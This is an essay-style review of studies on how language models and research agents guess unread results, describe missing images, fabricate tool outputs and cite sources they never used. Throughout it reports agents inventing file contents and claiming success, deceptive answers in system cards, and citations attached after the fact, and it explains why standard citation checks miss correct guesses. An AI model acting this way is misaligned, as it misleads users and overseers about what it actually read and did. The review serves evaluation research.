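An early test with unpublished data had discouraging results. In *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*, Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict how attitudes vary across 34 countries. They compared the predictions with a dataset of 2.3 million people that first appeared online after the models' training ended. The dataset covers explicit attitudes, which people report themselves, and implicit ones, which researchers usually infer from reaction times.

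The table gives the average correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the real pattern across countries.

| Subject | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Age | −0.40 | −0.12 |
| Gender and science | −0.19 | −0.07 |

GPT-4 did well only on explicit attitudes to sexuality, which are probably the most widely discussed of the six. A Google Scholar search for "sexuality attitudes" returned 2,710 results, compared with 26 for "implicit sexuality attitudes".

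GPT-4's predictions of implicit and explicit sexuality attitudes correlated at 0.95, as highly as repeated predictions of the same attitude. In effect, it predicted implicit attitudes as if they were the more familiar explicit ones. A research agent could make the same mistake with a paper that measures an unusual outcome, by describing what studies usually find for a more common one.

Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT was poor at predicting novel data. That was fair for the models and task they tested, but Vivalt's results show that it no longer holds in general. The data were also new only to the models, and the patterns might not have surprised a specialist.

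### Null results

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, had language models play the participants in experiments from leading social science journals. The first version, titled *Can AI replace human subjects?*, used only GPT-4. A 2025 revision added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3.

| | First version (154 experiments, GPT-4) | 2025 revision (156 experiments, three models) |
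|---|---|---|
| Main effects reproduced | 76.0% | 73–81% |
| Interactions reproduced | 47.0% | 46–63% |
| Significant effect where the original found none | 71.6% | 68–83% |

A main effect is the effect of one factor by itself, such as tarvolin reducing migraine days. An interaction occurs when one factor changes the effect of another, such as tarvolin helping some patients more than others. Claims about subgroups are claims about interactions, and the models reproduced only about half of the interactions.

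GPT-4 reproduced 76.0% of the main effects found in human participants, but it also produced a significant effect in 71.6% of the cases where humans showed none. A significant effect in the simulation was therefore very weak evidence that the original study had found one. If we count the remaining 28.4% of null cases as correct, the two rates average 52.2%, or about 0.04 after correcting for chance. This calculation is rough because a reproduced effect normally must also have the right direction, and the null cases may include interactions.

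Some of this failure comes from the simulation itself. Statistical significance depends on how much the answers vary as well as on how far apart the groups are, and simulated participants may vary too little. In an invented experiment, two groups of 100 people differ by 1 point on a 100-point scale, and the answers have an SD of 15. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, is

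15 × √(2/100) = 2.1

A difference needs to be about two standard errors to be significant, and this 1-point difference is only half a standard error. Suppose a model simulates the same groups and gets the difference exactly right, but its answers have an SD of only 3. The standard error falls to 0.42, which makes the difference 2.4 standard errors and turns the null result into a significant one.

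Cui and colleagues raise this possibility and note that the simulated results had narrower confidence intervals. Some of the original studies may also have been too small to detect a real effect, in which case the model could have predicted people's behaviour correctly while contradicting the paper. The 68–83% range doesn't estimate how often a research agent gets null results wrong, because an agent doesn't simulate participants before it writes that an effect was significant. It does show that a model can predict real effects well and still get most null results wrong.

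#### A test in which models expected too little

Some newer models err in the other direction. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models biological hypotheses, such as "drug D downregulates gene G in cell line C", and up to 16 results from related experiments. The models estimated the probability that a direct test, whose result they weren't shown, supported the hypothesis. Direct tests supported exactly half the hypotheses.

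Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave probabilities of support that were too low on average, whereas a general bias towards success would have made them too high. Both models could still rank the hypotheses to some extent. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Opus 5 gave the supported one the higher probability about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that their average squared error was no better than that of always answering 50%.

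The low estimates may be sensible, because most combinations of drug and gene in a large laboratory screen probably show no notable effect. Igoe and colleagues selected their cases so that half were positive. Telling the models to start from 50% made their probabilities somewhat better calibrated but their rankings worse. A model's starting estimate apparently depends on the kind of claim. It may predict that a published drug trial succeeded and that a single entry in a screening dataset shows no effect, and both predictions would usually be right.

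#### Clinical trials that fail

Clinical trials allow a better test of null results, because public registries list trials before anyone knows whether they will succeed. Lee proposes giving models the starting information for 200 to 500 completed trials and asking for the probability of success, but has not run the experiment. Lee expects the models to give failed trials probabilities that are too high. Comparing the average forecast for all the trials with the share that succeeded would test this better than looking only at the failed trials, since even an unbiased forecaster gives many of those a fair chance. The trials would also have to be recent, or the models might remember the results.

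To keep models from answering from memory, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CT Open*, built two sets of questions, 1,462 in all, from 554 drug trials whose results were not public before a cutoff date. Most ask whether the treatment did significantly better than its comparator on a particular outcome. Software searched the web, article databases and preprint servers for earlier reports of results and removed any trial for which it found one. A researcher then checked 50 of the remaining trials by hand, spending two to four hours on some of them, and found one doubtful case, a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

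Simple statistical models trained on past trials did about as well as language models on these questions, and sometimes better. Letting language models look up similar completed trials gave small and inconsistent gains. This makes it less likely that reading a dozen migraine trials would greatly improve an agent's guesses about tarvolin, even though records of similar runs helped a great deal in the AI experiments. Reading those trials might still help with a routine detail such as the dropout rate, which varies less from trial to trial than success does.

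*Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?* (2024) compared general language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, with HINT, a model built to predict trial outcomes. It reports that all the language models had trouble recognising negative outcomes, while HINT was better at this.

There is little direct evidence about research agents. None of these tests measures how often a current model correctly guesses a published null result from the paper's title or partial abstract.

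### Contested results

A systematic review gathers and weighs the studies on a question, and reviewers often conclude that the evidence doesn't settle it. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reach the same conclusions as reviewers from the same studies. Their test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation that specialises in systematic reviews. Each question compares an outcome between a treatment and its comparator, and the answer can be "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

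The models received the studies, so MedEvidence tests how well they weigh evidence rather than how well they guess. But only 114 of the 329 articles were available in full, and the models got abstracts for the other 215.

The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions. Random guessing among the five options would match 20% of the time, so its chance-corrected score is 0.53. The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower", worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst on "uncertain effect", an answer they rarely gave.

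The models often confused "uncertain effect", where the studies can't support a conclusion either way, with "no difference", where the studies are good enough to conclude that the treatments perform about equally.

One question was whether letting pupils and staff attend school with daily tests after contact with someone infected with the coronavirus led to more infections than ten days of isolation. In the only study, symptomatic infections were an estimated 4% lower with testing, but the confidence interval ran from 25% lower to 22% higher, and many test results were missing. The reviewers called the effect uncertain, but none of the 24 models gave that answer. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" based on symptomatic infections, although the question was about all infections.

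Models can also report conflicting evidence where the reviewers found a clear answer. Asked whether draining fluid after an operation affects the formation of lymph-filled cysts, DeepSeek V3 identified a disagreement between two studies and answered "uncertain effect". The reviewers had combined the two studies' numbers and found no significant difference.

#### How much disagreement matters

Polzak and colleagues report that DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, and 41% when none did. Some of this gap comes from counting the same model's success or failure twice. The researchers counted a study as agreeing if DeepSeek V3, answering the question from that study alone, gave the same answer as the review. If a question has only one study, "every study agreed" therefore means that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly when it read that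 study.

A second comparison avoids this problem. Cochrane reviews often include a grade for how certain the evidence is, and the models' accuracy rose steadily with that grade. But weak evidence and the answer "uncertain effect" usually go together, so this pattern partly reflects the same weakness.

The models still did worse on weak evidence when Polzak and colleagues told them to summarise each study's design and population and grade its evidence before answering. With this more detailed prompt, DeepSeek V3's overall accuracy fell by almost 20%.

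Most of the strongest models did better with full texts, where available, than with abstracts alone. DeepSeek R1, for example, scored 4.8 percentage points higher. Many weaker models did better with only abstracts, apparently because they couldn't handle long documents.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more willing to answer that the evidence is uncertain. But the probabilities from Igoe and colleagues' newer models tended to move too far after each new result, and depended on the order of the results. An agent that finds a single abstract on a disputed question could easily rely on it too heavily.

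None of these studies tested whether models guess the results of individual papers less accurately when the literature is divided. Models very likely do, because divided findings limit how accurate guesses can be, but the size of the drop for current models is unknown.

### What an average of 81% can hide

In this invented example, an agent guesses the main results of 1,000 studies that it hasn't read. Experts would have expected 800 of the results and been surprised by the other 200. The agent is right on 93% of the expected results and 33% of the surprising ones, so its overall hit rate is

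0.80 × 0.93 + 0.20 × 0.33 = 0.81

That is almost the same as the models' average on BrainBench. But someone who assumed that every study found what experts expected would be right 80% of the time. Measured against that base rate, the agent's score is only 0.05.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each study has just two possible results, the expected one and a surprising one.

| | Agent reports the expected result | Agent reports the surprising result | Total |
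|---|---|---|---|
| Study found the expected result | 744 | 56 | 800 |
| Study found the surprising result | 134 | 66 | 200 |
| Total | 878 | 122 | 1,000 |

In 134 of its 190 errors, the agent reported a surprising result as an expected one. When it reports the expected result, it is right in 744 of 878 cases, or 85%, so a reader who thought that result 80% likely learns very little. When it reports a surprise, it is right in 66 of 122 cases, or 54%, so the reader still can't tell whether the surprise is real.

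People often consult a paper to find out whether its result was unusual, as with tarvolin's dropout rate. For that purpose the relevant figure is 33%, the agent's hit rate on surprising results. The agent's overall hit rate will also be lower than 81% for a reader who mostly looks up studies known for unusual findings. If half the studies are surprising, it falls to 63%.

Vivalt asks what economists gain from research that only modestly changes people's beliefs, given how well models can forecast its results. The same question applies to a report based on guesses, because its most accurate sentences are mostly ones an informed reader could have supplied.

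The errors also add up when a report covers many studies of one question. Suppose 20 trials have tested a drug, and 4 of them unexpectedly found no benefit. At the same hit rates, the agent would correctly report about 1.3 of those 4 failures and wrongly report about 1.1 of the 16 successes as failures. Its report would list between two and three failed trials instead of four, and nearly half of those listed would actually have succeeded. The agent would be right about four trials in five, but its report would make a contested question look more settled than it is.

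## Correct statements about sources that were not used

When an agent correctly guesses a paper's result, it cites the paper in its report, and a reader who looks up the paper will find that it supports the claim. To see what such a citation lacks, it helps to separate three properties that readers usually assume go together.

### Access, support and use

An agent has **access** to a source if, during the task, it received the part of the text that settles the claim. The source **supports** the claim if the text states or entails it. The citation is **faithful** if the agent used the source to produce the claim, rather than producing a claim that happens to agree with the source.

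Suppose the full tarvolin paper reports that 61 of the 400 participants dropped out, 22 on the drug and 39 on placebo, and that the two groups took equal amounts of painkillers.

| What the agent did | What it wrote | Access | Support | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the paper and divided 61 by 400 | About 15% dropped out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Had the paper in its context but wrote the usual figure for such trials | About 15% dropped out | Yes | Yes | No |
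| Stopped at the paywall and guessed | About 15% dropped out | No | Yes | No |
| Opened the paper but took the placebo group's rate for the whole trial | About 20% dropped out | Yes | No | Yes |
| Had the paper in its context but assumed that fewer migraines meant fewer painkillers | Patients on tarvolin took fewer painkillers | Yes | No | No |
| Stopped at the paywall and made the same assumption | Patients on tarvolin took fewer painkillers | No | No | No |

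Use without access is missing from the table because an agent can't draw on text it never received.

The first three agents wrote the same true sentence, but if 124 people had dropped out, the first would have reported 31% and the other two would still have reported 15%. A log of opened pages would show that one of those two stopped at the paywall, but not that the other had the paper and ignored it.

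### When the paper was in the training data

Recall is harder to classify. Suppose the tarvolin paper was in the model's training text, and the model gives the dropout rate from memory without opening the page. The paper still helped produce that sentence. Similarly, few people would say that a doctor who quotes a trial from memory two years after reading it never used the paper.

But the doctor can usually remember reading it. A model keeps no record of which text a figure came from, so its "15%" might come from the paper, a press release, a review article or a blend of similar trials. Outsiders rarely know what the training text contained, and the model's memory won't include a correction the journal published later. For anyone relying on the citation, a recalled figure is therefore closer to a guess than to a figure read from the paper.

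*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The paper argues that a model that answers from memory should cite itself or give no citation.

Their definition is very hard to apply from the outside when the model remembers the answer and has also been given the document. If a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given a page that names Berlin, it will answer "Berlin" and cite the page whether or not it needed the page.

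### Citing a document for an answer that came first

Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalization" for when a model produces an answer without regard to the documents and then searches for a document to cite. They tested for it in Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to give answers with citations. They gave the model questions from Natural Questions, a set of real user queries answerable from Wikipedia, with five short passages for each.

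The researchers collected the model's cited answers and took short cited phrases from them, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They added each phrase to the end of a different passage that did not support it. They then asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
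|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The often-quoted "up to 57%" is the middle row. It is the share of doctored passages that Command R+ cited in one of three set-ups, apparently counting only runs in which it repeated the original phrase. It doesn't mean that 57% of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful, although the paper's abstract can easily be read that way.

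The test also can't show that the answers came from memory. The passage that originally supported the phrase was normally still among the five, so the model could have read the answer there and then carelessly added a second citation because the words matched. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test also assumes the inserted text doesn't change what the model bases its answer on. Checking this would require looking at the model's internal states.

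The experiment tested one model from 2024 on short answers to encyclopedia questions, so its percentages are weak evidence about current research agents. Wallat and colleagues also make a point about design that is less dated. Some systems write the answer first and then search for supporting documents, which makes their citations unfaithful by construction, however accurate they are.

### Questions about images that nobody supplied

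The closest experiment on unseen sources uses images instead of papers. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from X-rays to street scenes, and sent them to models without the images or any mention that they were missing. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and their variants described the nonexistent images without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described nonexistent images this way 90% to 100% of the time.

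The descriptions were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. They distinguish it from an ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an input it did receive. In a larger test, *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) found mirage rates of 57% to 75% in 14 models.

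#### How much of the score survived

Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from six standard tests. Three cover general subjects (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three cover medicine and biology (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). Without the images, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images, with a range of 60% to 99% on individual tests.

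This ratio isn't corrected for chance. Every VQA-RAD question has a yes-or-no answer, so a model that scores 70% with the images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random without them. For three of the tests, the paper gives enough detail to correct GPT-5.1's figures, if we assume five options per question on the first two and four on MMMU-Pro.

| Test | Correct without images | Correct with images | Share kept | Share kept after correction for chance |
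|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |

GPT-5.1 therefore kept about half of its above-chance performance without images, which is a large share but less than the headline figure suggests. Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model and test, the accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added. But in their counts for MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro got 32.1% right without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points, more than the accuracy without them. These counts may come from a separate run.

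The team also trained Qwen2.5, a much smaller, text-only model with 3 billion weights, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same collection, still without images, it beat all the leading models, which had the images, and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. It had learned patterns in that collection's questions and answers, much as the question-only models learned which answers were common in Evidence Inference.

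The researchers also removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left only 23% to 26% of the questions. After this, GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA with the images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random choice among five options. Presumably, the most plausible answer to many of the remaining questions was wrong, and the model did badly on those even with the image.

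#### Worse when told to guess

GPT-5.1 also answered three of the tests after being told that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in 5 and the same in 2.

Asadi and colleagues infer that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but also uses hidden patterns in how the test was written when it proceeds as if the image were there. This is plausible, but the comparison involves only one model and one wording, and the instruction also required a reason, which may have affected the answers.

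If the same holds for papers, tests that explicitly require a model to predict a result, such as SciPredict, underestimate how often the model is right when it guesses without saying so. An agent that admits it is guessing might also guess slightly worse than one that doesn't.

### Why training permits it

Asadi and colleagues suggest that models ignore images because training rewards only the right answer. A model that has already learned a great deal about language and medicine can often reach that answer without the image.

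Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, put this into mathematics. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer, and let H stand for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The most that a model can reduce its average training error by looking at the image is

H(A given Q) − H(A given Q and V)

Suppose the answer to "Is there a fracture?" is "yes" for 90% of the training images, and the image always settles it. The second term is then zero, and the first is

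−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.47 bits

If the answers were split evenly, it would be 1 bit. The more predictable the answers are, the less a model gains by learning to read the sources.

Ordinary training data contain no blank or mismatched images, so training doesn't penalise a model for answering when the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues propose that the model then answers as if it had been given the most likely image for the question. This would explain why Gemini 3 Pro reported diseases far more often than normal findings when Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked it to diagnose missing medical images. The most likely image may be one that shows disease because people tend to collect and publish images that show something noteworthy.

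As part of their remedy, Ahmed and colleagues trained models on questions paired with blank or wrong images, where the correct response is to decline. Across 15 training runs on 10 models, the share of such inputs that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Training the models to refuse in general, without these images, didn't have this effect. However, the trained models sometimes declined to answer questions about good images, 3.5% to 25% of the time in four runs of one model.

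The remaining mirages occurred mostly with wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. A research agent faces a similar problem when it has a paper's abstract instead of the full text, or a review that describes a trial instead of the trial report.

### One failure or two

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mirage Probes* that mirages come from two different failures. In the first, which they call textual bias, the model answers from the wording of the question and ignores the visual side. In the second, which they call a spurious image, the model forms an internal representation of a picture that doesn't exist and answers from that.

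Ben-Levi and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of two open models, Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, to tell mirage-like answers from others when the image was present. The probes generally worked best on VQA-RAD, the radiology test. For Ovis2.5, the wording of VQA-RAD questions made the model's probability for the correct answer slightly lower on average than an empty question did, whereas the wording of the other two tests raised it. The researchers reason that mirages on VQA-RAD must come mostly from spurious images, because the text helps so little.

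They present the division as a hypothesis, and their labels are another reason for caution. They labeled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, with and without the image. But an answer based on a proper examination of an X-ray would also get this label if the model's guess without the image happened to match.

Test designers can reword questions to reveal less about the answer, but that wouldn't stop a model from inventing an image. Research agents might fail in similar ways. An agent might write "about 15% dropped out" because the phrase is common in trial reports, or it might in effect invent a whole results section for tarvolin and then report from it. Statements drawn from an invented section would be more detailed and more consistent with each other, and so probably more convincing.

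### How far images carry over to papers

Asadi and colleagues limit their conclusions to models that combine images and text. The finding that applies best to other models is that a model asked about an input it never received can write as if it had received it. A report-writing agent is in the same position when it is told to summarise a trial's results but the page contains only the abstract.

The numbers from the image tests apply less well to agents writing about papers. The tests removed the source completely, but an agent usually has the title and abstract, so its guesses are better informed and some of its statements come from what it read. Most of the benchmark questions also offered a list of answers, and many came from public collections whose patterns a model could have learned. An agent writing about a new trial has no list of answers, so without the full paper it probably keeps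 a smaller share of its accuracy on exact details.

It is also unclear whether agents would write about missing text as readily as models describe missing images. Asadi and colleagues noticed that the companies' chat apps acknowledged a missing image more often than the same models did when called directly by programs. The difference largely disappeared when the prompt stated that it had one attachment. A paywalled page could have a similar effect, since it often lists the headings of the hidden sections.

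### Laboratories' tests of missing inputs

AI companies have run similar tests and reported them in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. For its GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. The older model o3 gave deceptive responses 87% of the time, and GPT-5 Thinking 9%. When the web browsing tool didn't work, the rates were 61% and 11%. OpenAI defines a deceptive response as one that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, so an undisclosed inference fits the definition.

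OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking on tasks with missing inputs and disabled tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. This may partly explain why the 9% is so far below the mirage rates that Asadi and colleagues found in the same generation of models, although their questions and scoring also differed.

The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December with GPT-5.2, gives these rates for questions with missing charts and for broken browsing tools:

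| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chart, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing chart, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |

The missing-chart test now counted any attempt to answer, so these rates can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 9%. The two newer models can be compared with each other, and GPT-5.2 answered without the chart much more often. OpenAI traced part of the rise to prompts with strict rules, such as an instruction to output only an integer, which the model followed instead of reporting that the chart was missing. Similarly, a user who asks a research agent for a table of 20 trials with a column for dropout rates may lead it to fill in rates it didn't find.

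Both models handled the broken browsing tool, which returned an error each time, far better than a missing chart. The same pattern appeared with the sabotaged tools in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment. Since a paywall rarely triggers an error, the rates for missing charts are probably the better guide to how an agent will behave when it reaches one.

Later cards suggest progress, though not on every measure. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with 500 prompts that needed a tool it didn't have and 500 that referred to missing material, such as an attachment. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside guide to the card, the model avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of the first set and 93.8% of the second. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 26.0% of the first set. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the model as less likely than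 its predecessors to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. But when it had to answer factual questions from memory, it declined fewer than Mythos 5 did and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a possible rise in fabricated facts on typical ChatGPT requests. The company thinks the rise may be an artefact of how it removed personal details from the conversations. In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI tracked a behaviour in which a model uses its calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

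These tests cover inputs that are entirely missing and tools that fail. An agent that receives only the abstract and fills in the rest of the paper is harder to test, because much of what it writes will be honest and correct.

### Copied misprints

People also cite papers they haven't read. Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints in reference lists to estimate how often. If one author gives the wrong page number for a paper and later authors repeat it, they probably copied the reference from someone else's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury inferred that many people who cite a paper have never read it.

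Suppose 1,000 articles cite the tarvolin trial, and 50 of them give a wrong page number, but with only 10 different wrong numbers among them. If each wrong number began as one author's mistake, the other 40 articles, or 80% of the 50, copied theirs. Copying a correct reference can't be detected this way, but there is no obvious reason why it should be rarer. If it was equally common, about 800 of the 1,000 references were copied.

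Someone can read a paper carefully and still paste its reference from another article, so a copied reference doesn't prove that they didn't read the paper. The method also depends entirely on errors, because all 1,000 references would look the same if nobody had mistyped a page number.

Research agents leave fewer errors of this kind because they usually take the title, authors and page numbers directly from a database. An agent that has read only the abstract can therefore produce a flawless reference. If it also guesses correctly about the rest of the paper, neither the reference nor the sentence contains a mistake that could reveal that the agent didn't read the full paper.

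## Why checking claims against sources misses correct guesses

The usual way to test a research agent's citations is to look up each cited page and ask whether it supports the claim. A correct guess passes this test as easily as a correct reading. The argument rests on three premises:

1. Agents sometimes infer what they did not read.
2. Many of these inferences are right.
3. The usual check asks only whether the source supports the claim.

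If all three hold, correct guesses pass the check, so evaluators can detect guessing only when a guess is wrong. How much this matters depends on how often agents guess, how often they are right, and what evaluators do when they check.

### How agents fill gaps

Models have described images nobody gave them and invented values after a tool failed. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a case closer to research, in which an agent couldn't download a file, so it made up the contents, saved them locally and reported success.

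In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had already visibly failed, for example because a web page timed out or an attachment was missing. Without special instructions, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses and gave details they had no evidence for in 28.3%. Most of this happened under pressure. Among the first three models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the false-success rate was 85% when the request forced a choice and close to zero when it was neutral. The tasks differed between these groups, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

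Recent models will therefore usually report a failure they can detect if the user asks neutrally, but many failures are hard to detect. A web server normally marks a successful reply with the code 200. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, fetched more than 7,000 web pages with a simple program and found that 20.9% of those returned with this code lacked their main content. The program instead received an empty frame whose text loads later, a bot check, an error message or some other substitute. The pages were labelled automatically, and a closer review of a sample suggests that the true share is somewhat lower.

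The share was 23.2% among pages that an older set of answers had cited. Four document and journal hosts (Scribd, MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer) accounted for two-thirds of the robot tests and block pages in that group. Zhang had no category for paywalls, so an article page that showed only an abstract probably counted as complete.

Sethi and colleagues examined the standard instructions in nine software frameworks for building agents and found that none specifies what the model should do when a tool fails.

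Many agents also work from very little text. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Luna's search tool returned excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, or roughly 90 words. On one set of questions, Luna opened none of the pages it cited for 45 of its 65 reports. Those reports aren't all guesswork, because an agent can read some claims straight from an excerpt. None of these studies measures what share of the claims in an ordinary report are guesses, so any calculation has to assume that share.

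### Right answers without the source

Measured rates of correct guesses range from about one in five for laboratory results to about four in five for the direction of an effect. The argument holds as long as a substantial share of guesses are right, and an agent can raise its share by being vague when an exact figure would be hard to guess.

In *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a rough idea of how often reports contain true statements with no visible source. They had agents write surveys of academic topics and compared each cited statement with the page it cited. For each uncited statement, they collected three verdicts from each of two Gemini models with web access and took the majority.

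| System | Cited statements that match the cited page | Uncited statements judged true |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.9% | 95.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 72.9% | 92.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with search tools | 73.7% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search tools | 59.2% | 96.1% |
| OpenAI o3 with search tools | 31.4% | 82.2% |

The two columns use different standards, because a statement can be true without appearing on a particular page. Uncited statements may also be more general, and some may come from pages that the agent read but didn't cite. Still, every system wrote true statements more reliably than it matched statements to sources. The truth of a statement is therefore poor evidence that the agent used the page it cites.

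One could argue that many such statements aren't guesses, because the model was trained on the papers and recalling them counts as having read them earlier. This argument has some merit because recall, unlike a guess based on similar trials, can include information about the particular paper.

But a model can't reliably distinguish recalling a claim from guessing it, and memory was less accurate than searching in the tests on magnetic materials. The support check also gives the same result for recalled and guessed claims. Counting recall as a kind of reading doesn't help anyone find out whether the agent consulted the source it cites.

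### What the usual check examines

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a procedure that many later evaluations share. A language model extracts every pair of a statement and its cited web address from a report and removes duplicates. Software then downloads the text at each address, and the model checks whether that text supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs in which it does, and ranged from 78% to 90% for the four research agents tested.

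*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) reuses this procedure, and *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) similarly has a model judge each claim against its source. *ResearcherBench* (2025) writes the check as a formula, in which the judge receives the claim, the surrounding context and the text of the source. These three inputs would be the same whether the agent had read the source carefully or never opened it.

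Perplexity's research agent had the highest citation accuracy of the four agents. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that it is better at recalling relevant content from the text it retrieved. That may be so, but an agent that correctly guessed what its sources said would get the same score.

Checking whether cited links work tells us even less about whether a model read its sources. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses cited by ten models and agents. Depending on the system, 3–13% probably never existed, since they didn't work and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy. The team suspects that OpenAI's agent did better than Google's because it cites only pages it visited, but notes that outsiders can't verify this.

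*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) put questions to a small OpenAI model with web search and recorded what each search returned. All 22,315 addresses the model cited were among its search results, so it invented no links in that test. This doesn't show that the model opened any of the pages, because a title and a snippet are enough to cite one.

The score also depends on whether the evaluator can read more of a source than the agent did. If the full text is freely available but the agent never opened it, the evaluator can read it and count a correct guess as supported. If both stop at the same paywall, the evaluator sees only the abstract and counts a guess about the rest of the paper as unsupported, even when a reader with a subscription could see that it is right.

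Sometimes the evaluator can't retrieve a source. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that about 15% of URLs returned an error because of a paywall or a missing page, and they excluded those sources from the scores that depend on full text. This removes some of the cases that matter most, because paywalled papers are among the sources an agent is most likely to guess about.

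### Fourteen models and their citations

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, split the quality of a citation into three parts. They had 14 models write cited reports on research questions. Software separated each report into claims and links, and the team then tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. A language model made the last two judgments. These are the results for eight of the models:

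| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open-source) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

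Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models, but the linked pages supported the claims 39% to 77% of the time for the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A reader who clicks a link will usually find a page on the right subject and could easily take that as confirmation of the claim.

The cited pages supported a smaller share of the agents' claims as the agents searched more. When Onweller and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, the share was 78.6% with two tool calls, 45.9% with ten and 16.7% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% with two calls to 57.9% with 150. A report based on two calls can cite only a few pages, so the starting figures are rough, but the decline is large and continues after that point.

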